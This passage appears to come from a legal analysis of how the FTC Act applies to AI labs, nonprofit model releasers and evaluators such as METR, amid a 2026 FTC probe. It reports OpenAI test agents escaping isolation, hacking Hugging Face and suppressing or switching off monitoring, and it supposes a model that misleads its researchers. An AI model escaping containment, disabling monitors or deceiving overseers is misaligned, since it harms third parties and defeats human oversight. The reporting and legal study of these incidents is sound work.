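That satisfies Section 4, which doesn't require profit to be a company's only aim. The Act covered the American Medical Association even though its business services might have been secondary to its charitable work, and a company with shareholders is much more clearly covered.

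Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trust affects how the company makes decisions, but the profits still belong to the shareholders, whose number is about to grow through a stock offering. Anthropic publicly filed for the offering on October 26, 2026, and warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

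A public mission may give the FTC more grounds to act, because a company that promotes itself as unusually careful is making claims that customers may rely on, and those claims can be deceptive. But the FTC cannot enforce the mission itself. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the balance, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024, which did not change its position under the FTC Act.

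### Charities and universities that release models

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a Seattle charity that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It trains language models called Olmo and publishes their weights, training data and code. If Ai2 falsely announced that it had removed private medical records from the training data, the FTC's power to sue would depend first on the agency's two-part test for nonprofits.

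Ai2 easily meets the first part, which requires the activity to be connected to the public purpose. It exists to do AI research for the public good, and publishing a model is a direct way of doing that. An institute that sells chatbot subscriptions to pay for unrelated research would have more difficulty showing this connection.

The second part concerns who benefits from the money. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for science. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it gains a little whenever an open model becomes popular. The FTC counts benefits to private interests even if they aren't profits in the traditional sense, a position Ferguson repeated in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. But Nvidia's gain is very indirect. The company isn't a member of Ai2, and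 anyone who makes or rents out suitable chips gains in the same way. The FTC would have a better argument if Nvidia had received something the public did not, such as exclusive early use of the models.

High salaries could be a problem for some AI charities. In a footnote, Ferguson cited a Supreme Court opinion for the point that "extraordinary salaries" may be dividends under another name. Machine learning researchers are expensive, and OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was purely a nonprofit. A charity that has to match what companies pay for the same skill can reasonably call this a cost of research, but it would struggle to defend a founder's pay that way if the pay rose with revenue from a model.

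Ai2 would very probably pass both parts of the test, so the FTC could not sue it over the medical records. That protection would not cover a company that used Olmo in a product. If the company told its customers that the training data contained no medical records, it would be making the claim itself. Nor would the protection cover companies that grow out of a charity's research, such as Xnor.ai, a start-up that came out of Ai2 and that Apple bought in 2020.

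EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. It had no legal form when it released its first models, including GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it set up a nonprofit only in 2023. The group was protected from the FTC because its volunteers weren't in business for profit. Lacking a corporate charter would not have been enough, because Section 4 includes unincorporated associations. After the blood bank decision, the FTC could hardly have avoided the for-profit requirement by suing the volunteers as individuals.

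Private universities are in much the same position as Ai2. When the FTC dismissed its case against the College Football Association, it accepted that television revenue was not private profit if it went to universities. Releasing a model for free, as a Stanford University research group did with Alpaca in 2023, is less commercial than earning television revenue.

Public universities may have a second defence. In 1990, in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the FTC Act. That ruling might not protect a state university laboratory that publishes a language model, because publishing a model does not look like an act of government. The laboratory could still argue that it is not organized for profit.

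### METR and the FTC's investigation

METR, based in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own and studies whether those abilities are dangerous. The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating the AI industry. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the investigation included Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which both companies had used to analyse safety incidents involving their AI agents. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency expected to send demands for information in the following weeks.

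The FTC sent its first demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. An unnamed source in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said other organizations would receive theirs later. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not name them. None of these reports named METR as a recipient. Infobae wrote in early November that the FTC had not yet taken formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

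The official's remark does not make clear whether the FTC suspects METR itself of breaking the law or only wants evidence from it about the companies.

The FTC would have difficulty bringing a case against METR. METR has no member companies whose profits it could increase, and it gives its reports away. It has said that it does not take payment from developers for evaluating their models, although they have given it free access and computing credits. The FTC would have to argue both that METR runs a business for its own profit and that its technical reports mislead consumers.

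An evaluator that sold safety certificates would be more exposed, as the FTC's case against TRUSTe shows. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, started as a nonprofit and became a for-profit company in 2008. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised and of letting clients keep describing it as a nonprofit. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. A for-profit AI evaluator that skipped its tests would face the same kind of case. A nonprofit evaluator could contest the FTC's jurisdiction, but that defense wouldn't be open to a developer that advertised the certificate. The developer also couldn't escape liability by showing that it had trusted the evaluator, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

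### Demanding documents from a nonprofit the FTC cannot sue

The FTC can serve civil investigative demands on nonprofits despite the nonprofit exclusion. Section 20 of the FTC Act has its own definition of "person", which includes any "legal entity" and people who act under the authority of state law. The FTC can serve a demand on any such person if it has reason to believe that the person may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice.

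The agency relied on this definition against WPATH, the transgender health association that it later sued in Texas. In January 2026 it demanded records about WPATH's members and what they receive, its financial ties to drug companies and clinics, and the drafting of its clinical guidelines. Most of the requests went back to January 2021, but some had no time limit. WPATH asked the Commission to cancel the demand, arguing in part that it was a nonprofit. The two sitting commissioners refused.

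Ferguson, who wrote the order, gave two reasons. First, the FTC may need a nonprofit's records to find out whether it really is a nonprofit, which the agency can hardly do if it must accept the organization's own description. Second, the nonprofit may also hold evidence about someone else. Ferguson cited a 2010 decision in which the Commission said it could seek records from an organization it might have no power to sue, because they could help it investigate the for-profit telephone fundraisers who made calls for the organization.

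This second reason would very likely justify a demand to METR, because its records of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents behaved would be relevant to an FTC investigation of what those companies told customers about safety. METR could not refuse just because it had promised a developer confidentiality, since a private contract doesn't override a lawful demand. Such demands could make evaluators' work harder, because a developer may share less with an outside tester if it expects the government to collect the tester's notes.

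If the FTC has to ask a court to enforce a demand, the recipient can argue that the demand is too broad, too vague or too expensive to answer, or that it violates the Constitution.

An organization that challenges an FTC demand for material as irrelevant usually has little chance of winning. Courts enforce the demand unless the material is plainly irrelevant to the investigation, and they accept the FTC's view of relevance unless it is obviously wrong. They also tend to postpone arguments about whether the FTC Act covers an organization until the FTC sues. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took that approach in *FTC v. Ken Roberts Co.* (2001), although it allowed for exceptions when the agency obviously has no authority.

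### The rulings for WPATH and the Endocrine Society

Two medical nonprofits did stop the FTC's demands in 2026, but on First Amendment grounds. The Endocrine Society, a charity for hormone specialists with more than 18,000 members, had received a demand much like WPATH's. Both groups publish guidelines that support some gender transition treatment for minors, and they sued in Washington in February. The Endocrine Society's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the FTC wanted to silence it, take away its members and drain its finances.

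On May 7, Chief Judge James Boasberg granted both groups preliminary injunctions. He found that they were likely to show the FTC had issued the demands in retaliation for their speech, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) reported. To win a retaliation claim, an organization must show that its speech was protected, that the government acted against it because of that speech, and that the action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.

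The evidence on causation was unusually strong. In the WPATH ruling, Boasberg wrote of "extensive evidence of animus and wafer-thin justifications", according to The Advocate's *Federal judge blocks FTC probes into trans medicine groups*. Officials had publicly accused WPATH of lacking scientific integrity before the investigation began. Boasberg also considered President Trump's executive orders against such treatment and a memo Ferguson wrote before his appointment, according to Erin in the Morning's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Government Has Animus Towards Trans People*.

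WPATH could show that the demand had affected its speech, because it had suspended courses and closed a club that discussed journal articles. Boasberg was especially concerned about WPATH members' private communications. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, he relied on a 2026 Supreme Court decision, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, in saying that government demands for a nonprofit's private member information discourage protected activity.

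The injunctions did not rest on the nonprofit exclusion. WPATH's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) denied that the FTC had jurisdiction over it, but brought claims only under the First and Fourth Amendments. Published accounts of the rulings report no decision on whether the FTC Act covers either group. Boasberg could find retaliation without deciding that question, because the First Amendment protects both companies and charities from retaliation. The rulings therefore give a nonprofit AI developer no new argument that it is outside the Act.

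The FTC had argued that a retaliatory investigation might not violate the First Amendment, and some appeals courts agree. In its order against WPATH, the agency also played down an earlier injunction that the media watchdog Media Matters had won against one of its demands. Ferguson noted that the judge had said her ruling depended on facts unique to Media Matters. After two more losses for the FTC, that ruling is harder to dismiss as an exception. But all three injunctions were preliminary and came from trial judges in the same court.

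WPATH's victory was also narrow. The FTC stated in its *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that it had withdrawn the demand, and that the injunction had covered only that demand. By then the Texas case had begun. WPATH asked Boasberg to stop it, but he declined in July because he did not think the two cases were closely enough related, according to *DDC won't protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex* (2026). An organization can defeat a demand for its records and still face a lawsuit on the same subject.

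Other courts may be less willing to look at the government's motives. In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived a Justice Department subpoena to QueerDoc, which provides transgender care by telehealth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care* (2026), two of the three judges held that a president may align law enforcement with his policy goals, and that President Trump's goal of ending this care didn't justify canceling the subpoena. The court sent the case back for QueerDoc to make its other arguments. The subpoena came from a different agency and went to a provider of treatment, so the decision doesn't directly contradict Boasberg's. But METR is in California, and if the FTC went to court there to enforce a demand, the judge would have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

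METR would need evidence that the FTC was punishing it for its views. Ferguson told Reuters in September that the logs of the AI incidents showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae. If METR had publicly concluded otherwise, it could cite that remark, but a disagreement about logs is far weaker evidence than the executive orders and public attacks in WPATH's case. The FTC also has an obvious reason to ask for METR's incident records, so a demand limited to them would probably survive a challenge. METR would have a much better case against a demand that also sought its donors' names or its staff's private discussions of AI policy.

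## Internal use, research and testing without a customer

The incidents that drew METR into the FTC's investigation happened during testing, when AI agents were working for their own developer rather than for a customer. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce" and doesn't require a sale. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on chips affects commerce even if it sells nothing.

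Deception and unfairness both depend on consumers, so to reach work that stays inside a company, the FTC has to find either an effect on people outside the company or a misleading statement to potential customers.

### Work that affects nobody outside the company

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a laboratory without customers. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two partners in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. They announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. The FTC Act covers the company because its investors hope for a return, but it sells nothing as long as it keeps to that plan.

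Suppose the company trains a model, discovers that it sometimes misleads the company's researchers, and keeps using it to write code for the next model without telling anyone. A deception case fails because the company has made no claim to consumers. Its silence isn't deceptive either, because it has offered consumers no product and so the silence can't mislead them about a purchase. An unfairness case fails because the model misled only employees doing their jobs, and no consumer was injured.

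The founders did make some public statements, including that their business model would shield safety work from short-term commercial pressure. If that turned out to be false, investors might have a complaint, but misleading investors is mainly a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Engineers who took jobs there because of the promise might also feel cheated. The FTC has sometimes protected people looking for work, and in 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle claims that it had exaggerated what its drivers could earn. But that case was about pay, and it would be a considerable stretch to apply the same reasoning to a false promise of careful research.

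Some of OpenAI's incidents seem to have stayed inside the company. In early October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that swarms of experimental agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

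These incidents make much weaker cases under Section 5 than a false advertisement does, because the victim was the developer, though anyone worried about losing control of AI would probably find them more troubling. If the systems had held customers' conversations or payment details and the agents had exposed them, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary data security case.

The FTC's best argument about purely internal work is that unfairness includes practices that are "likely to cause" injury. On this view, a laboratory that runs a dangerous model carelessly acts unfairly even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A federal judge in California rejected a similar argument in 2017. The FTC had sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, over security flaws that could have let strangers spy on the owners. The FTC didn't identify anyone whose data a stranger had seen, and Judge James Donato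 dismissed the unfairness claim because a mere possibility of injury wasn't enough. A case about purely internal work would probably be harder to make, because the people at risk wouldn't have bought the product, as D-Link's customers had.

A record of past accidents would help the FTC's case. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the state's lawyers it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, a developer with that history can't easily call the next escape speculative. But the FTC would have to show that the escape was likely to harm consumers, and an agent can leave its test environment without hurting anyone.

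The FTC can still seek information about internal use, for instance by ordering a company under Section 6(b) to report on its use of unreleased models. Some newer statutes, including California's 2025 law on frontier AI, expressly cover internal use and apply even when no consumer is involved.

### When an internal tool affects the public

From about 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside vendors in hundreds of its stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It never offered the system to shoppers, and it told employees not to reveal that the system existed. When a camera matched a shopper's face to a picture in Rite Aid's database, the system alerted staff.

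The FTC sued in December 2023, alleging that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that employees acting on them had followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one store, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, the system reported sightings of one person more than 900 times, in more than 130 stores.

Most of the failures the FTC called unfair happened inside the company. Rite Aid hadn't tested the accuracy of its facial recognition system before using it. It had filled the database with poor-quality pictures, trained its staff badly, and kept no proper record of how often the alerts were wrong. These failures came under Section 5 because they affected shoppers.

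A developer that uses an unreleased model on its own customers is in the same position. If it used the model to find fraudulent accounts, and the model wrongly locked out thousands of paying subscribers, the FTC could make the same argument about testing and record-keeping, even though the developer had never sold the model.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The case therefore shows what the FTC was prepared to argue, but no judge ruled on the argument. The commissioners who brought the case have left. Their successors say they want evidence of real injury before calling a practice unfair, though a child searched by mistake would seem to meet that standard.

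Rite Aid's shoppers hadn't bought the cameras, but they were still its customers. For people with no connection to the company, the FTC has stronger authority than a settlement, a Ninth Circuit decision. *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010) concerned a website that let users create and send checks without properly confirming that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. Over about six years, users whose accounts the company later froze for fraud created checks worth more than $400 million.

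Many of the victims had never heard of Neovi's website, but the court held that its owners had caused them substantial injury, because fraud was a predictable result of how they ran the service. If a developer's AI agents emptied strangers' bank accounts during a test, the FTC would have an easier case than it had against Neovi, because it wouldn't have to explain why the company was responsible for someone else's fraud.

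Losing money from a bank account is a familiar consumer injury. The Act does not define "consumer", and it's less clear how a court would treat a harm unrelated to buying, saving or using a service. If an agent under test corrupted a university's climate data, the university would suffer a real loss, but the FTC would struggle to explain how it was harmed as a consumer.

### When a safety framework is a promise to consumers

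Developers also make public statements about conduct that outsiders don't see. In a safety framework, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Much of what these frameworks cover happens before any customer sees a model.

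Privacy policies are the closest thing to a safety framework in the FTC's past cases, since they also describe what a company does out of its customers' sight. The FTC has been suing over broken privacy promises since the late 1990s. Its 2020 case against Zoom is a useful comparison because some of Zoom's claims were technical. Zoom said it encrypted meetings so that only the participants could read them, but it kept keys that could unlock them. It also said it stored recordings in encrypted form as soon as a meeting ended, but it left some unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. Several of these claims appeared in guides for hospitals and other technical documents, not in advertisements.

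Zoom settled, and its promises were about its customers' own data. A promise about how a developer tests an unreleased model is less closely related to what the customer is buying. The FTC would face a few obstacles in a case over such a promise.

"We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, while "We run experimental agents only in isolated environments" is specific enough to check. Many commitments in developers' safety frameworks fall between the two, and some are conditional. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also said that models with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment, and that those with "Critical" capability needed them during development as well. A developer could therefore test a "High" model carelessly without breaching the wording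 of such a framework.

Failing to keep a promise doesn't prove that the promise was a lie, and companies may change their policies if they do it openly. The FTC would have a stronger case against a claim about current practice, such as that staff monitor every test, if the company knew or should have known it was false.

The developer would argue that its internal precautions are not material to the purchase, because someone who pays for ChatGPT to plan dinners gets the same recipes however OpenAI runs its tests. But people often care how a company makes a product, and the FTC accepts this in other fields. For example, a false "Made in USA" label on a shirt is deceptive even if the shirt is as warm as one sewn in Ohio. The FTC could also rely on its presumption that express claims are material, which would leave the developer to show that subscribers don't care about containment.

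The FTC would do better to focus on business customers. A bank that lets an AI agent read its email and change its files has a practical reason to ask whether the developer can keep its agents under control. Its staff may well read the developer's safety framework before signing a contract. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular audience by how a reasonable member of that audience would understand it, so it doesn't matter that a teenager with a free account would never open the framework.

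People who don't buy anything from the developer may have believed the framework and felt safer because of it, but the belief didn't affect any choice they made about a product. For the same reason, a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence could probably publish a framework and ignore it without violating Section 5 until it had something to sell.

The developer would probably also raise the First Amendment. It could argue that a safety framework contributes to public debate about AI and is addressed to governments and researchers, so it is not an advertisement. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a state-law case, *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). Nike had used press releases and letters to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the court held 4–3 that these statements were commercial speech because Nike was addressing potential buyers. The US Supreme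 Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that on September 29, 2026, several of the companies also promised the government that they would set up safety systems for major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, in a pledge signed at the White House. The pledge is voluntary, but Zweifel-Keegan argued in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce commitments like these. He works for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members would advise companies on such cases.

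There is a limited precedent for the FTC to enforce the White House pledge. From 2009 it sued companies that had falsely told the public, usually on their websites, that they took part in Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. The FTC can use the same reasoning against a developer that repeats the White House pledge to its customers and then ignores it, but it cannot enforce a promise that a company made only to the President.

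Even a successful case might not make anyone safer. A company can comply with an order against a false claim by dropping the claim. The FTC often asks for more in settlements. Zoom, for example, had to set up a security programme and let outsiders assess it. But in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have "reasonable" data security, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. An order to test AI models "safely" would have the same weakness. Relying on deception claims also gives cautious companies a reason to make their next published frameworks vaguer.

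### The intrusion into Hugging Face

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment in July 2026. AI agents running on the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. IBTimes UK puts the number of agents at about 700.

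OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and called it unprecedented. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were outside the test environment and using other people's computers.

Most of the five questions for a Section 5 case are easy to answer here. OpenAI Group is a for-profit company, it acted in the United States, and a case doesn't require that anyone paid. The only difficulty is identifying consumers.

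#### Whom the attack harmed

Hugging Face is the obvious victim. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the agents compromised parts of the infrastructure that runs its live service. A business can be a consumer under the FTC Act. In 2008 a federal judge in Illinois let the FTC sue a finance company, IFC Credit, on behalf of small businesses and nonprofits that had signed misleading equipment leases. But those organizations were customers in the transaction that harmed them, and Hugging Face wasn't buying anything when the agents broke in. To treat it as a consumer, the FTC would more or less have to say that anyone a company injures is a consumer, which would leave the word with no effect in the statute.

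Hugging Face's users are more promising as injured consumers. Many are students, hobbyists and small developers who keep models and data on the site, and they are plainly consumers of its service. They don't need to have dealt with OpenAI, because the victims in *Neovi* had no dealings with the website that injured them. The FTC would need evidence that the attack affected these users, for example that the agents read or altered their private files, exposed their account details, or interrupted a service they had paid for. Damage to Hugging Face's servers doesn't by itself prove any of this.

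As for everybody else, the California Attorney General argues that any product or service that relies on a computer system or the internet could be at risk in a future loss of control. This may well be true, but this kind of argument failed against D-Link. The FTC would be more persuasive if it could point to consumers already harmed in one of OpenAI's other incidents. In one, an agent reached non-public files on an Australian health statistics site, although OpenAI said the agent had accessed no personal health data, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*.

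#### What OpenAI had promised

A deception case doesn't require harm to customers, and OpenAI's own customers suffered no obvious harm from the attack. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges OpenAI also claimed to have robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage. It calls these statements misleading to "both OpenAI's customers and the public".

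The FTC could use only the part about customers. If OpenAI made the claims in roughly those terms, they are specific enough to be false, and the attack is good evidence that some of them were false. But the wording is the state's summary, so a judge would want to see what OpenAI wrote, where it appeared, and whether people choosing an AI product were likely to come across it. A line in a sales document for business customers would help the FTC much more than a remark in a research paper.

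The state also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them in experiments. That might be reckless, but the allegation partly helps OpenAI, because a claim about ChatGPT's protections could be true even while the company was testing an unprotected version of the same technology. The FTC therefore has to find a false statement about the testing itself.

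An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That would not excuse a false claim, because a company can deceive its customers about a problem its competitors share, but it might bear on what customers reasonably believed. OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. California treats those warnings as proof that the company knew the danger, but OpenAI could say that it was telling customers not to take its assurances as a guarantee.

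OpenAI's statements since the attack could matter more in future than those it made before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening the controls on its agents, building more isolated test environments and investing significantly more in being able to intervene quickly. It made these promises when customers had good reason to worry, so if it failed to keep them while continuing to repeat them, it would be hard to argue that customers did not care about them.

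To get a federal court injunction under Section 13(b), the FTC would also need to show that the problem was continuing. That would be difficult if its only evidence were a single attack in July, followed by new safeguards. The alleged 80 losses of control would help show a continuing problem, as would any misleading claims still on OpenAI's website.

On the public evidence, the stronger case seems to be that OpenAI deceived its business customers. An unfairness case would depend on what happened to Hugging Face's users. If the attack affected none of them and OpenAI had promised its customers nothing about testing, Section 5 would not cover the best-known AI accident of 2026, even though OpenAI is subject to that law.

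### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened its investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI's announcement in July, so the Hugging Face attack didn't start the investigation. A senior official told Reuters that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies but that the attack made the matter more urgent. In 2023, the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking about its security practices, its handling of personal data and how it developed its models.

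When the FTC confirmed the investigation on September 30, the official said it concerned the potential dangers that AI poses to consumers, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The person with knowledge of the inquiry said the FTC would examine whether the companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and would probably look at harm to consumers from out-of-control AI systems, according to The Indian Express.

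On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and the companies' safeguards, as well as marketing materials and documents on their privacy policies. Curi's source said the agency was focusing on possible consumer protection violations.

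That combination of documents fits the law quite closely. Incident records would show what happened and whether it affected any consumers, and marketing materials would show what the companies had told them. With both, the FTC could compare a company's claims about its testing with its own account of how the tests went. These are also natural documents to request early, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the request.

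#### Ferguson's view of liability

The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that Ferguson, speaking at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, said he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose" with desires of their own. He suggested that developers who instruct agents should answer for the harm the agents do. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that the incident logs showed the systems carrying out instructions.

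OpenAI describes the same events differently. The Los Angeles Times quotes it as saying that highly capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Somebody at OpenAI told the agents to complete a test, but there is no public sign that anybody told them to attack Hugging Face, so whether the attack counts as following instructions depends on how broadly one reads the instructions.

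The FTC doesn't have to prove intent under Section 5, so it hardly matters there who is right about this. In *Neovi* it was enough that the injury was predictable. Intent matters far more in hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan reported testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, that the main federal hacking statute is poorly suited to agents because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. That gives the government a reason to turn to the FTC instead.

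But Ferguson's argument only establishes who is responsible, not that the harm fell on consumers, which is the weakest point in a case about Hugging Face. A developer can accept responsibility for everything its agents do and still argue that the FTC is the wrong agency to bring the case.

Ferguson also suggested that the FTC could use its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. In 2024 the agency accused Blackbaud, which stores donor records for charities and schools, of acting unfairly by waiting too long to give its customers accurate information about a breach. Most of the donors had never dealt with Blackbaud, so the case fits the idea that strangers to a company can be consumers. However, Blackbaud lost data that it held itself, whereas in the Hugging Face attack the victim held the data and the developer was the intruder. The FTC would have to argue that a company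 whose agents break in somewhere has a duty to tell the people whose data they reached, and it would again need to show that the agents had reached such data.

Ferguson's position on AI has hardened. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. At the end of 2025, when he was chairman, the agency cancelled the settlement because the case had not met the requirements of Section 5. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

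There isn't necessarily a contradiction. In Rytr's case, other people might have misused the tool, and Ferguson thought the FTC had not shown that anyone suffered substantial injury. In the Hugging Face case, the developer was running the agents itself, and they did real damage. But OpenAI's lawyers would surely cite Ferguson's Rytr dissent against him, in which he insisted on proof of substantial injury to consumers. He would have to prove such injury to Hugging Face's users.

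#### What has happened since

The FTC has not yet argued any of these theories in court. Ferguson gave his view of agents at a conference, and the agency has described the purpose of its investigation through spokespeople and unnamed officials. Courts have accepted that a company can unfairly injure people it never dealt with, as in *Neovi*. But no court has held that a developer violates Section 5 when its agents break into another company's systems during a test, or when it fails to follow its own safety framework.

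The government has tried to get information in other ways. According to Curi, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced in early October that all AI companies must report safety incidents immediately and fix the cause. The FTC Act contains no such general duty.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26 but would not confirm whether it had demanded the same from OpenAI executives, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. A civil investigative demand compels testimony only to the FTC, although CBS News had earlier written that the agency could make the companies testify before Congress. OpenAI said it would work constructively with the agency, Infobae reported.

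As of early November, the FTC had not announced a date for the testimony. A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI on September 29, claiming that the Hugging Face attack resulted from an unfair business practice that threatened the public with serious harm. California sued under state law on November 16.

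## Free releases of model weights

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the underlying models and could shut them down. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the weights, run them on their own computers, alter them and pass them on, usually without paying or notifying the developer.

A free release puts other people between the developer and whoever gets hurt, and each of them makes it harder to hold the developer responsible. This is a bigger problem for the FTC than the fact that users don't pay, which is a fairly small one.

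### Free products and the FTC Act

The FTC has brought cases over free online products for years. In 2013 it accused Goldenshores Technologies, maker of a free Android flashlight app, of passing users' precise locations to advertising networks without properly telling them. Tens of millions of people had downloaded the app. In 2019 Facebook, which is free to most of its users, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC privacy order.

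These users gave their data in exchange, whereas someone who downloads model weights often gives none. The FTC's 2015 case against Oracle suggests that this difference matters little. Oracle gave away Java, a program that many websites needed in order to work, and told people that installing its updates would keep their computers safe and secure. According to the FTC, the updates often left in place older, insecure versions of Java that hackers could still attack. The FTC's complaint was that Oracle had misled people about the safety of free software. Oracle settled, so no court ruled on the theory, but a laboratory that publishes free weights with a false claim about safety tests would be doing something very similar.

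Injury is harder to measure when a model is free. A customer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot that doesn't work has lost at least $20, while someone who downloads a useless model for free may have lost only a few hours. Unlike the FTC Act, some state statutes also require a purchase.

### From the laboratory to the patient

Suppose a for-profit laboratory in Boston publishes the weights of a medical model for free. The laboratory claims in the model card, its description of the model, that physicians checked the model's answers about drug doses. A hosting site stores the file. A start-up in Ohio downloads it, fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own data, and sells a $10-a-month app that tells parents how much medicine to give a child. A father follows the app's advice, and his daughter becomes seriously ill.

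#### The laboratory

If no physician checked the answers, the FTC has a good deception case against the laboratory. The claim that physicians checked them is specific enough to prove false, and it misled the start-up's engineers, who are the audience for a model card. Businesses can count as consumers, though the businesses in the equipment lease case had paid.

The laboratory would point to its licence, since open-weight licences usually disclaim all warranties. The popular Apache 2.0 licence, for example, provides the work "as is". Such a disclaimer can protect the laboratory if the start-up sues for breach of warranty. It helps much less against the FTC, whose 1983 policy statement on deception warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. But the disclaimer matters a good deal if the model card doesn't mention testing, because a free file provided "as is" doesn't carry the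 implied claim of fitness that a sale does.

If the laboratory made no false claim, the FTC would have to show unfairness. The child never dealt with the laboratory, but the victims in *Neovi* hadn't dealt with the company that injured them either. Neovi, however, ran its website, received complaints about fraud and could freeze accounts, whereas the laboratory cannot see the Ohio app or switch it off.

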